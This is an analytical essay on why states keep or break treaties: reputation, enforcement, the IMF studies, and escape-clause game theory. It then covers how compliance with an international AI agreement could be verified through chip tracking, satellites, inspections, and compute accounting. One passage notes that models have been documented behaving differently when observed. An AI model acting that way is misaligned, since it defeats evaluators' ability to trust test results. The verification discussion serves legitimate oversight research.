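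A bad reputation in one field also doesn't necessarily carry over to others, since a government that defaults on its debts may still be a dependable military ally. And a state can lose trust without breaking any law. The American order of June 2026 probably breached no treaty, but Canadian and French leaders still used it to argue for relying less on American AI. That harms the United States, but the harm would build up over years, while the order lasted 18 days.

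### Breaches that nobody intended

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two scholars of international law, thought that most states intend to keep their promises. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) summarises their argument that breaches usually come from vague treaty language, a lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes that a government cannot control. The Chayeses therefore favoured better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They considered sanctions a poor tool because sanctions are expensive, only major powers can impose them alone, and they may set off a long exchange of reprisals.

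Part of the Icesave dispute fits this account well. Nobody had settled what the deposit directive required of a state, and Iceland's guarantee fund had far too little money. But a lack of means does not explain why Iceland moved domestic accounts to a new bank and left the foreign ones behind, or why the Czech government helped three banks and not the fourth. Both governments chose whom to protect, and advice or a clearer text would have changed their choices only if they had also had a reason to choose differently.

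The claim that states generally mean well is hard to test. Chayes and Chayes themselves held in *On compliance* (1993) that no empirical procedure could establish the overall level of compliance with international agreements. Other scholars who shared their approach did rely on high compliance rates, and Downs and colleagues directed their criticism at that evidence.

### What a high compliance rate can hide

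Downs and colleagues accepted that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. They compared treaties to the pieces a school orchestra plays. If a school cuts rehearsals by three-quarters and its orchestra makes no more mistakes than before, we cannot tell from the number of mistakes whether the rehearsals were useless or the orchestra switched to easier pieces.

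States choose their treaties in a similar way, and rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect everyone to break. Downs and colleagues therefore asked how "deep" a treaty was, meaning how far it required states to change what they would otherwise have done. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because a state gains almost nothing by breaking it.

In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% can sustain a 5% cut if each threatens just two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer threats, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a threat to retaliate forever sustains a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is more general.

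They found much the same pattern in practice. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement, let both sides expand their nuclear arsenals roughly as they had already planned. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol took effect. But as trade rules became more demanding, governments strengthened enforcement, and the WTO made it much harder for a losing state to block a ruling. The United States has since avoided rulings by appealing them to a body with no judges, so enforcement no longer matches how demanding the trade rules are.

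Oil tankers are the most useful example because governments tried two sets of rules on the same problem. From 1954, they limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Supporters of the Chayes view credited the transparency, while Downs and colleagues credited the threat of detention. Both were probably necessary, since inspections deter little if inspectors can't act on the breaches they find.

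A weakness of the argument is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues admitted that their measure of depth was crude. They also had to explain treaties that required large arms cuts without providing for punishment, such as the one on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. They suggested that these cuts looked deeper than they were because the Soviet system was ending. That is plausible for the agreements of the early 1990s, but the missile treaty dates from 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear.

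### Do treaties change states, or attract the willing?

The best statistical evidence comes from the IMF. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. Iceland's capital controls of 2008, for example, still allowed such payments. Members choose when to accept the article, cannot formally withdraw their acceptance, and receive no direct reward for it.

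A 2000 study by the political scientist Beth Simmons covered up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. States that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement restricted payments in about 26% of the years observed, and the others in about 76%. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and dependence on IMF credit. After allowing for these differences, Simmons found that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She thought governments were staking their reputations to reassure markets.

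von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the states had largely selected themselves. She compared it to testing a drug by letting people decide whether to take it and then comparing their health. Her strongest evidence is what happened before states signed. In roughly the last four years before a state accepted Article VIII, the share of such states with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. By then they behaved much like states that had already signed. The IMF encouraged this, because it usually pressed a member to remove its restrictions first and to accept the article afterwards.

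Some differences between the two groups, such as a finance minister's commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein used a statistical model designed to correct for such hidden differences and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) took an estimate of about 13 points from her results, half the original figure.

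Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty that is costly to break should deter governments that don't intend to keep it, and can still restrain the others when they are tempted to break it later. A government might also remove restrictions early because it is about to sign. Simmons and Hopkins showed that much of the drop from 27 points came from other changes in von Stein's model, including how it accounted for the time since a state's last restriction.

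They then paired countries that signed with similar countries that didn't, matching them on recent restrictions and on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. But the margin of error was wide, from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and they found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signings. Matching also can't remove unmeasured differences between the countries.

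Article VIII therefore probably does restrain governments somewhat, but how much is unclear. The result is weaker evidence about emergencies, because it compares states over a year or two after signing, and few of them can have faced anything like Iceland's collapse in that time. If the states that join an agreement are those that expect to comply easily, years of good behaviour are little guide to what they will do when compliance becomes hard.

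### When is a promise worth keeping?

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, makes it possible to say how hard is too hard. Suppose two states cooperate year after year, and each will stop for good if the other breaks the agreement. Four numbers describe one state's choice:

- R is the yearly value of cooperation.
- P is the yearly value after cooperation has collapsed.
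- T is what the state gets in the year it breaks its promise, while the other side is still cooperating.
- δ (delta) is the weight it puts on next year. If δ is 0.6, it values a benefit next year at 60% of the same benefit today.

A state that complies gets R this year and every later year. One that breaks its promise gets T this year and P from then on. The loss of R − P in every future year, converted to today's value, adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). The state therefore complies if

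T − R ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

The left side is the extra gain from breaching this year, and the right side is the value of the cooperation that the breach would destroy.

Suppose R is 3, P is 1 and δ is 0.6. The right side is then 0.6 × 2 / 0.4 = 3. In a normal year T is 4, so a breach gains the state 1, less than 3, and it keeps its promise. In a crisis T rises to 9. A breach now gains 6, more than 3, so the state breaks the agreement even though it knows what it will lose.

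Each mechanism above changes one of these numbers. Punishment lowers P, and so does a bad reputation if it drives away other partners. Monitoring reduces T, because a state caught quickly has less time to profit. Money and technical help can raise R by making compliance less of a burden.

A crisis also tends to reduce δ, the weight a state places on the future. A government that may fall next month has little reason to care about cooperation in five years. If δ drops to 0.3, the right side falls from 3 to about 0.9, and the state would break its promise even for the gain of 1 that it resisted in a normal year. An emergency can therefore destroy an agreement in two ways, by raising the gain from a breach and by lowering the weight on the future.

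### Paying for a temporary exit

Negotiators could try to make the threatened punishment severe enough to deter violations even in the worst crisis, but the other states might be unwilling to carry it out. An escape clause instead lets a state depart from its promise for a year, accept a penalty k, and then return to full cooperation.

With the same numbers, all later years together are worth 4.5 today if cooperation survives and 1.5 if it collapses. Adding this year's value and setting k at 2 gives these totals.

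| Choice | Normal year (T = 4) | Crisis year (T = 9) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comply | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Pay 2, then return | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Break the agreement | 5.5 | 10.5 |

If the price of using the escape clause is between 1 and 3, the state complies in normal years, and in a crisis it pays to use the clause and then returns to compliance. Below 1, the state would gain by using the clause every year, so its promise would mean very little. Above 3, it would rather break the agreement in a crisis than pay, so the clause would make no difference.

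The example is simpler than any real agreement. In it, everything returns to normal after one crisis, both sides know all the numbers, and someone can collect the price. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, analysed a richer version for trade. In their model, political pressure for protection changes unpredictably every year, and each government knows its own situation but not the other's. Without an escape clause, their condition for lasting cooperation has the same form as the one above, but it has to hold for the greatest temptation that might ever arise. An agreement that suits ordinary years can therefore still be certain to fail eventually. They also found that escape clauses should make agreements easier to reach, since governments are less afraid of committing to terms they may later regret.

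Governments know more than outsiders about the pressure they are under, so they can exaggerate it. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) also includes this problem in a model of trade agreements. Charging a price for exit reduces the problem, because a government that would gain only 1 from exit won't pay 2, whatever it claims. The legal defence of necessity lacks this advantage, since a tribunal has to judge how serious the emergency was, often years later.

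Collecting the penalty for suspending a commitment is harder. Rosendorff and Milner reasoned that a state would pay voluntarily and in public, because the others would treat a failure to pay as a breach. An international body would only have to report whether the state had paid. This works if the state has the means to pay. In October 2008 Iceland was short of foreign currency, so demanding a cash penalty that month would have been useless. Trade agreements often avoid this problem by letting a state compensate the partners it has harmed without cash, for instance by opening another market to them.

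Their model can also overstate how much cooperation escape clauses produce when those clauses rely on promises of future good behaviour, because it counts a year in which a state pays to escape as a year of cooperation.

If δ is 0.3 in the example, any price low enough to keep the state in the agreement is also low enough that the state would pay it every year. The agreement would formally remain in force, but the state would hardly ever do what it had promised.

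Rosendorff and Milner's model has a more serious gap when applied to promises of equal treatment. The state that escapes loses k, but its partner doesn't receive it. The partner tolerates the escape because it may want to use the clause itself one day. That may satisfy a government, but if Norvia leaves Sudrian savers unpaid, those savers gain nothing from the possibility that Sudria will do the same to Norvians ten years later. A clause meant to protect foreigners would have to send the payment to the people harmed by the escape.

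### Which treaties contain these clauses?

If penalties help hold states to their commitments, governments should use exits with lighter penalties more often. Trade rules offer some evidence. Under GATT's original escape clause, a country that protected an industry owed its partners compensation or faced retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Rosendorff and Milner. They used the rules against dumping (imports sold at unfairly low prices), which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. In the 1990s negotiators tried to draw governments back to the escape clause by removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of protection.

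The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of rules cover different complaints, but it also fits later events. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2018, it invoked the security exception, which doesn't require a state to compensate its trading partners.

In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports that 19% of a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations have an escape clause and 70% let a state withdraw. Only 13 have neither provision and no time limit. So states nearly always leave themselves a way out, but it is usually permanent rather than temporary.

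*What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) reports that punishment clauses are more common than escape clauses and that promises of help are very rare.

| Field | Agreements | With punishment clause | With assistance for compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Economics | 103 | 46% | 1% |
| Human rights | 41 | 44% | 2% |
| Security | 47 | 17% | 2% |
| Environment | 43 | 9% | 7% |
| All | 234 | 33% | 3% |

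These figures fit poorly with Chayes and Chayes's view that assistance is one of the best ways to secure compliance, although governments may help one another without writing it into the treaty. Koremenos also found that punishment clauses were about 30 percentage points more likely where states had a strong incentive to cheat, and about 42 points more likely where a government might struggle to bind itself or its successors, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But this is evidence of what negotiators thought they needed, not of whether the punishments worked. Koremenos also counts punishment clauses generously, including treaties that merely let a state complain to the UN Security Council.

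Few security agreements provide for punishment, even though cheating is most dangerous in them. Koremenos suggests that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose and rely on an unwritten understanding instead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has no punishment clause, although its members have strong reasons to want one. Agreements that lacked a clause when her model predicted one tended to be between democracies and less democratic states. Leaving punishment unwritten lets governments go easier on their friends, which suits powerful states better than weak ones.

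Arms control treaties also tend to lack temporary escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner attribute this to politics, because voters and companies put less sudden pressure on governments over missiles than over imports. Another, simpler reason is probably that a state can recover from a year of another state's higher tariffs. In the model, both states still exist the next year with much the same options, which might not be true after a year of unrestricted weapons building. The model may not fit an AI agreement either, if a state could use a one-year exit to train a system that gave it a lasting advantage.

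### Medical exports in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic tested GATT's rule against export bans. The rule has an exception for temporary bans that relieve a critical shortage of food or other essential products, and a government that uses it owes its trading partners no compensation.

As the model would predict, governments used it freely. By 23 April 2020, the WTO's secretariat had counted 80 countries and customs territories with new export bans or limits, mostly on masks, medicines and other medical supplies. Of these, 72 were WTO members, counting each European Union country separately. Only 39 of the 72 had notified the WTO, including 27 EU countries covered by the EU's notification.

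Counting the EU as a single member, 13 of 46 WTO members had reported their measures. Not all the others were in breach, because members have up to six months to report. But a hospital trying to find out where it can still buy masks needs that information sooner.

Governments lifted their pandemic export limits at very different speeds. Germany banned exports of protective equipment on 4 March 2020, even to other EU countries, and lifted the ban about two weeks later. Before then, the EU introduced a common licensing scheme for exports to the rest of the world, partly so that members would stop blocking exports to each other. That scheme ended in late May, after about ten weeks. More than twenty pandemic limits around the world were still in force in late 2022.

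Most governments returned to open trade, and the agreement survived. In the model, states return because they value future cooperation. But governments also had less to gain from keeping masks at home once factories made more and shortages eased, so it is hard to separate the two causes.

The European case resembles Ireland's bank guarantee. An outside authority got governments to treat their neighbours equally within weeks, and it could offer them something in return, here a shared barrier against everyone else. The barrier moved from Germany's border to the EU's. Although Iceland and Norway belong to the single market, it shut them out for a few days before the EU exempted them.

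## How could a breach of an AI agreement be detected in time?

Governments could probably catch a large prohibited training run before it finished if they already had inspectors or monitoring equipment at the data centre. They would be much less likely to catch one on undeclared chips. States' promises so far provide for neither inspectors nor monitoring equipment, and many of the technical tools are still designs or prototypes. Governments would also have little time, because a run that takes nearly ten months on 10,000 chips takes one month on 100,000. If a state suspended inspections in a crisis, the others would have to rely mostly on satellites, intelligence agencies and informants.

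### What states have agreed so far

TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada have signed, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. The European Parliament approved the EU's accession in early 2026 by 455 votes to 101. The EU's member governments then still had to give final approval, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

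The convention requires members to protect human rights and democratic institutions from harmful uses of AI. They can choose laws or other measures to suit the severity and likelihood of each risk, so they are mostly obliged to make an effort. Other governments can see whether a member has passed a law, but the convention sets no limit on AI training that an inspector could measure. China did not take part in negotiating the convention.

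The United States and China have promised each other even less. In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*). In September 2026 the two governments opened a new dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In mid-November the notification system was still not operating, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026, citing Reuters).

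Even a working channel for reporting incidents would not detect a breach, because it relies on each government to report its own. Governments are often slow to report their own actions, as they were in notifying the WTO of their pandemic export limits.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no terms. In a single interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" involving AI, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A single drone strike would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second. The Chinese state news agency gave an even broader account, saying Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always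 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A commitment to keep military AI under human control would be hard to verify even if states agreed on its wording. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares this with verifying a 1987 treaty that banned one of two Soviet missiles with identical first stages. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons. A military AI model's code and weights give no comparable sign of whether it will obey an order it ought to refuse. Large training runs are easier to monitor because they need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity, and weeks or months of work.

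### Chip registries and tracking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitoring of such runs into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared chips are used as their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. For both tasks, they first need to know where the chips are.

A registry records each chip's owner and location. Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a US–China agreement, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with how the United States already regulates addictive medicines.

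New chips are the easiest to register because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). In November 2026 the United States and nine partners said they would work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA. But Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML have their headquarters, were not among the ten.

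Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this figure, think further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

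Three researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, one of whom Tavenner interviewed, compared ways to check a chip's location for export controls. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and a "ping" test, which times how long a chip takes to exchange signals with trusted servers, met all four requirements. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within three milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai, because even light needs about 25 milliseconds for the round trip. In every one of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

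A ping shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. The ping also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore expect remote checks to need better chip security. Inspectors, however, could start counting chips by hand straight away if governments let them in.

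### Finding undeclared data centres

Satellites can be used to look for undeclared data centres without the state's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten judge them reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

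The cooling equipment of a data centre a tenth of that size looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to the airspace. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the other government controls access to the records.

These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think clusters near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their figure of 10,000 rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart put more trust in tracking the chips themselves, partly because several small data centres can work together on one training run.

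### On-site inspection

Inspectors with physical access to a declared data centre can use existing equipment to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet.

In addition to chip counts and visits to declared sites, an agreement would need challenge inspections, which let a party demand a visit to a place it suspects. Counting chips does not show what they are computing, and inspectors who can visit only declared sites would not find undeclared ones.

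Inspections can also help spies. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the same cluster may do permitted research, commercial work and intelligence analysis. An inspector checking for a banned training run could learn which sites support national security and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. Daley proposes that inspectors collect only what they need to judge compliance, and that the host be allowed to check what they keep. Nobody has yet shown that this can be done against a determined state.

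### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could count every chip and still not know what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator logs the work its chips have done. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough to violate the agreement.

Small gaps in monitoring can matter when there are many chips. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and inspectors can account for 95% of their time. The missing 5% equals 50,000 chips working full-time. If each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days, provided the operator could combine them.

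Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check the operator's logs:

- **Security features built into the chips** could record what each chip does. They would give the most complete picture, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' designers and manufacturers, and operators might have to replace insecure chips.
- **Network taps** would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Technicians could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
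- **Sensors such as power meters** would estimate how much computing a site was doing. They could also go into existing data centres, but would probably need a separate trusted cluster to analyse the results.

The two methods that use external devices require access to the building, and all three need safeguards for confidential data. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three methods until researchers make substantial progress.

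Limiting the connections between chips may be easier. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They think this would require physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see the operator's code.

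### Testing the models themselves

An agreement might also limit what a model can do. Evaluators would then have to test the model without stealing it and confirm that the version they tested is the one in use. One approach uses a secure area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides sensitive data from both. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

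Inspectors could also use cryptography to establish which model is in use. In late 2026 Anthropic and academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, but producing one takes about 72 times as much chip time as an ordinary reply. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical. Proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to the total chip time, and could still deter an operator who did not know which replies inspectors would choose.

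Such a proof shows which model answered, but not whether it is dangerous. Researchers have documented models that behave differently when observed, so even a genuine model can give misleading test results. Chinese safety guidance also recognises this risk, according to The Indian Express. But China's rules give outside evaluators no continuing access during training, and in the United States such access has only been proposed. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would learn of a forbidden training run after it had ended.

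### Whistleblowers and interviews

Engineers, technicians and managers may know about a hidden data centre or a false log that equipment misses. Baker and colleagues therefore count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as further layers of monitoring. All three have precedents and could begin without new technology.

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report, and protection from their own government as well as their employer. Interviewers need access to staff, but intelligence agencies can often work without the other state's consent. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small, carefully chosen team might keep a violation secret for months, and a forbidden training run could finish sooner.

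### How long would inspectors have?

The length of a training run equals its total number of operations divided by the combined speed of its chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 289 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000.

| Operations in the run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
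| 10^25 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A run that starts just after an inspection gives inspectors the least time. Suppose they need five days to confirm their findings, and governments need ten more to stop the run. Inspectors would then have to arrive within the first 14 days of a run on 100,000 chips, or within about the first 274 days of a run on 10,000 chips.

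Surprise visits would have to be frequent to help much. Random visits averaging one every 30 days would have a 63% chance of missing those 14 days entirely. Cutting that chance to 5% would take a visit every four or five days on average, even if every visit during a run exposed it. For the largest sites, it would be simpler to keep inspectors there permanently or monitor the chips continuously.

The same calculation gives a worrying result for undeclared chips. Smugglers reportedly brought more than 450,000 chips into China in two years. If a tenth of them ended up in one cluster and ran at the assumed speed, they could complete 10^26 operations in 64 days.

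Detecting a training run on its last day might also be too late, because the operator could already have copied a nearly finished model. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants chips that report during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

### What a limit on run size would miss

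Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Lower limits are harder to police because shorter training runs can break them. A run just over 10^24 operations takes three days on 10,000 chips, so even weekly inspections could miss it.

Better training methods make timely detection harder. If researchers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, a cluster that had needed 289 days would need only 29. As methods improved, a fixed limit on computing would allow more capable models every year, so the parties would have to lower the limit and detect smaller training runs to keep up with the risk.

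Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. They can train an existing model further, let it do more computing each time it answers, or use its outputs to help train another model. A state that steals a model's weights doesn't need to train it at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted an international agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly address this by setting a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models.

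A state could spread a large training run across many data centres, each with too few chips to attract attention. A limit on run size would then have to apply to the combined computation at all the sites, and inspectors would have to monitor fairly small sites. Run size is still useful to monitor, because large runs are hard to hide and leave evidence before the model is finished. But an agreement would also need other rules and a way to revise the limit.

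### What arms control suggests about inspectors

Governments have more than sixty years of experience inspecting weapons. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015.

In two-party treaties, 95% of the inspectors came from the parties. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In treaties with many members, about 47% of inspectors worked for an institution. One organisation can coordinate hundreds of inspections more easily, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

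Those institutions also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement should rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use on-site inspections as a backup.

The data contain ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment. All seventeen are in two-party treaties. An AI agreement among more states could include both kinds of clause, which would protect monitoring methods that don't require the monitored state's permission.

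The data cover what negotiators chose, but not how often those choices exposed a violation. AI also differs from most weapons in that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and inspection rules would need frequent revision. Pay is another problem, since international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

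The closest comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency compares a state's declarations with its own inspectors' findings and information from other sources, so a false declaration has to fit the other evidence to escape detection. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools for use with AI.

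Krawec rated an open-source database the most feasible of the three tools she discusses in detail, because researchers could build one without any government's consent. She gave a low rating to an inventory of each data centre's hardware, because it would need an international body with the power to demand one. But most other checks on an AI agreement depend on that inventory. Timing is also a problem. The IAEA reaches its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, and on that schedule a state could finish a 289-day run between assessments.

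### How the reports combine these methods

Researchers agree more about which methods to use than about how to combine them. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, three technical and three that rely on people. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so if one failed, the others might still detect a violation. This backup works only if the layers have independent weaknesses, and a government that controls the buildings, the staff and the electricity records could interfere with several layers at once.

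*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and others, gives a more optimistic timeline, finding that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse each other's records without exposing secrets. The report expects technical and political barriers to make some other AI activities much harder to verify.

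Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead focus on AI chips. Their draft would gather the chips into monitored facilities and switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify. It would also require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably detect only data centres at least roughly 600 times that size, so enforcing this rule would depend heavily on tracking and informants.

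Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals focus mainly on controlling known facilities and less on finding hidden ones. They consider hidden facilities the problem most likely to defeat an agreement as dangerous models come to need less computing. They assume that governments can overcome legal and commercial obstacles, and do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's national enforcement.

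The technical tools for verification were still not ready in December 2026. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that an immediate pause in training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let those data centres reopen for permitted work, so states would give up less by joining and keeping an agreement.

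### When a state suspends inspection

Suppose Norvia, the fictional country from earlier, has 100,000 declared chips. During a border conflict it expels inspectors, saying they might pass secrets to its enemy. The fear may be genuine, since inspections do reveal useful information. But Norvia could also use the crisis to start a forbidden training run, and its neighbour Sudria would have less evidence than before to judge which was happening.

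| Method | After Norvia expels inspectors |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | Continue, but do not show what the chips compute |
| Foreign intelligence | Continues |
| Whistleblowers | Can still report, probably at greater personal risk |
| Tracking of new chips | Continues in the countries that make and ship them |
| Location pings | Continue only if Norvia lets the chips answer |
| Cameras, meters and network taps | Stop reporting if Norvia disconnects them |
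| Reruns of logged work and model tests | Stop without Norvia's cooperation |

Earlier inspections would still be useful. If inspectors had confirmed on the day they left that no large run was under way, Sudria would know that Norvia needed at least 29 days to complete 10^26 operations on its declared chips. If their last full check had been 20 days before they left, the minimum could fall to nine days. Ordinary dispute procedures would use up much of this time. Trade rules, for example, impose a 20-day wait even in urgent cases, which is more than two-thirds of the 29 days.

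An AI agreement could therefore state in advance that expelling inspectors counts as a breach. Under nuclear rules, other states can presume that a government is hiding a violation if it refuses to cooperate, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat the refusal itself as a breach. Sudria could then respond to an expulsion without having to prove what Norvia's chips were doing.

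However, automatically presuming guilt might be too harsh on a state with a real emergency. Negotiators could let such a state exclude inspectors if it first switched off its largest clusters and left sealed equipment in place to confirm that they stayed off. Small groups of chips with slow outside connections could keep running hospitals and other essential services. This would resemble the escape clauses in trade agreements, with the state giving up computing power in exchange for secrecy. It would not help a government that wanted those clusters for its own defence, and such a government might break the agreement instead.

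The other parties also have to be willing to act on what they see. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a powerful country protects the suspected state. They propose automatic inspections after unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the first accusation. Detecting that activity would still require data from inside the country, so the rules would also have to trigger an inspection if that data were lost.

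### Can anyone verify Chinese compliance?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks compliance with an AI agreement can't be verified. In September 2026 he contrasted AI with Cold War arms control, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). A few days earlier he had called China "very unlikely to join a global agreement" (The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). These objections are separate, since China might refuse an agreement that inspectors could verify or accept one that they couldn't.

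Verification researchers reply that distrust is the reason to verify. *If you can't trust then verify* cites the American inspectors outside the Soviet missile factory, who made a treaty possible between governments that did not trust each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology could let the two countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other.

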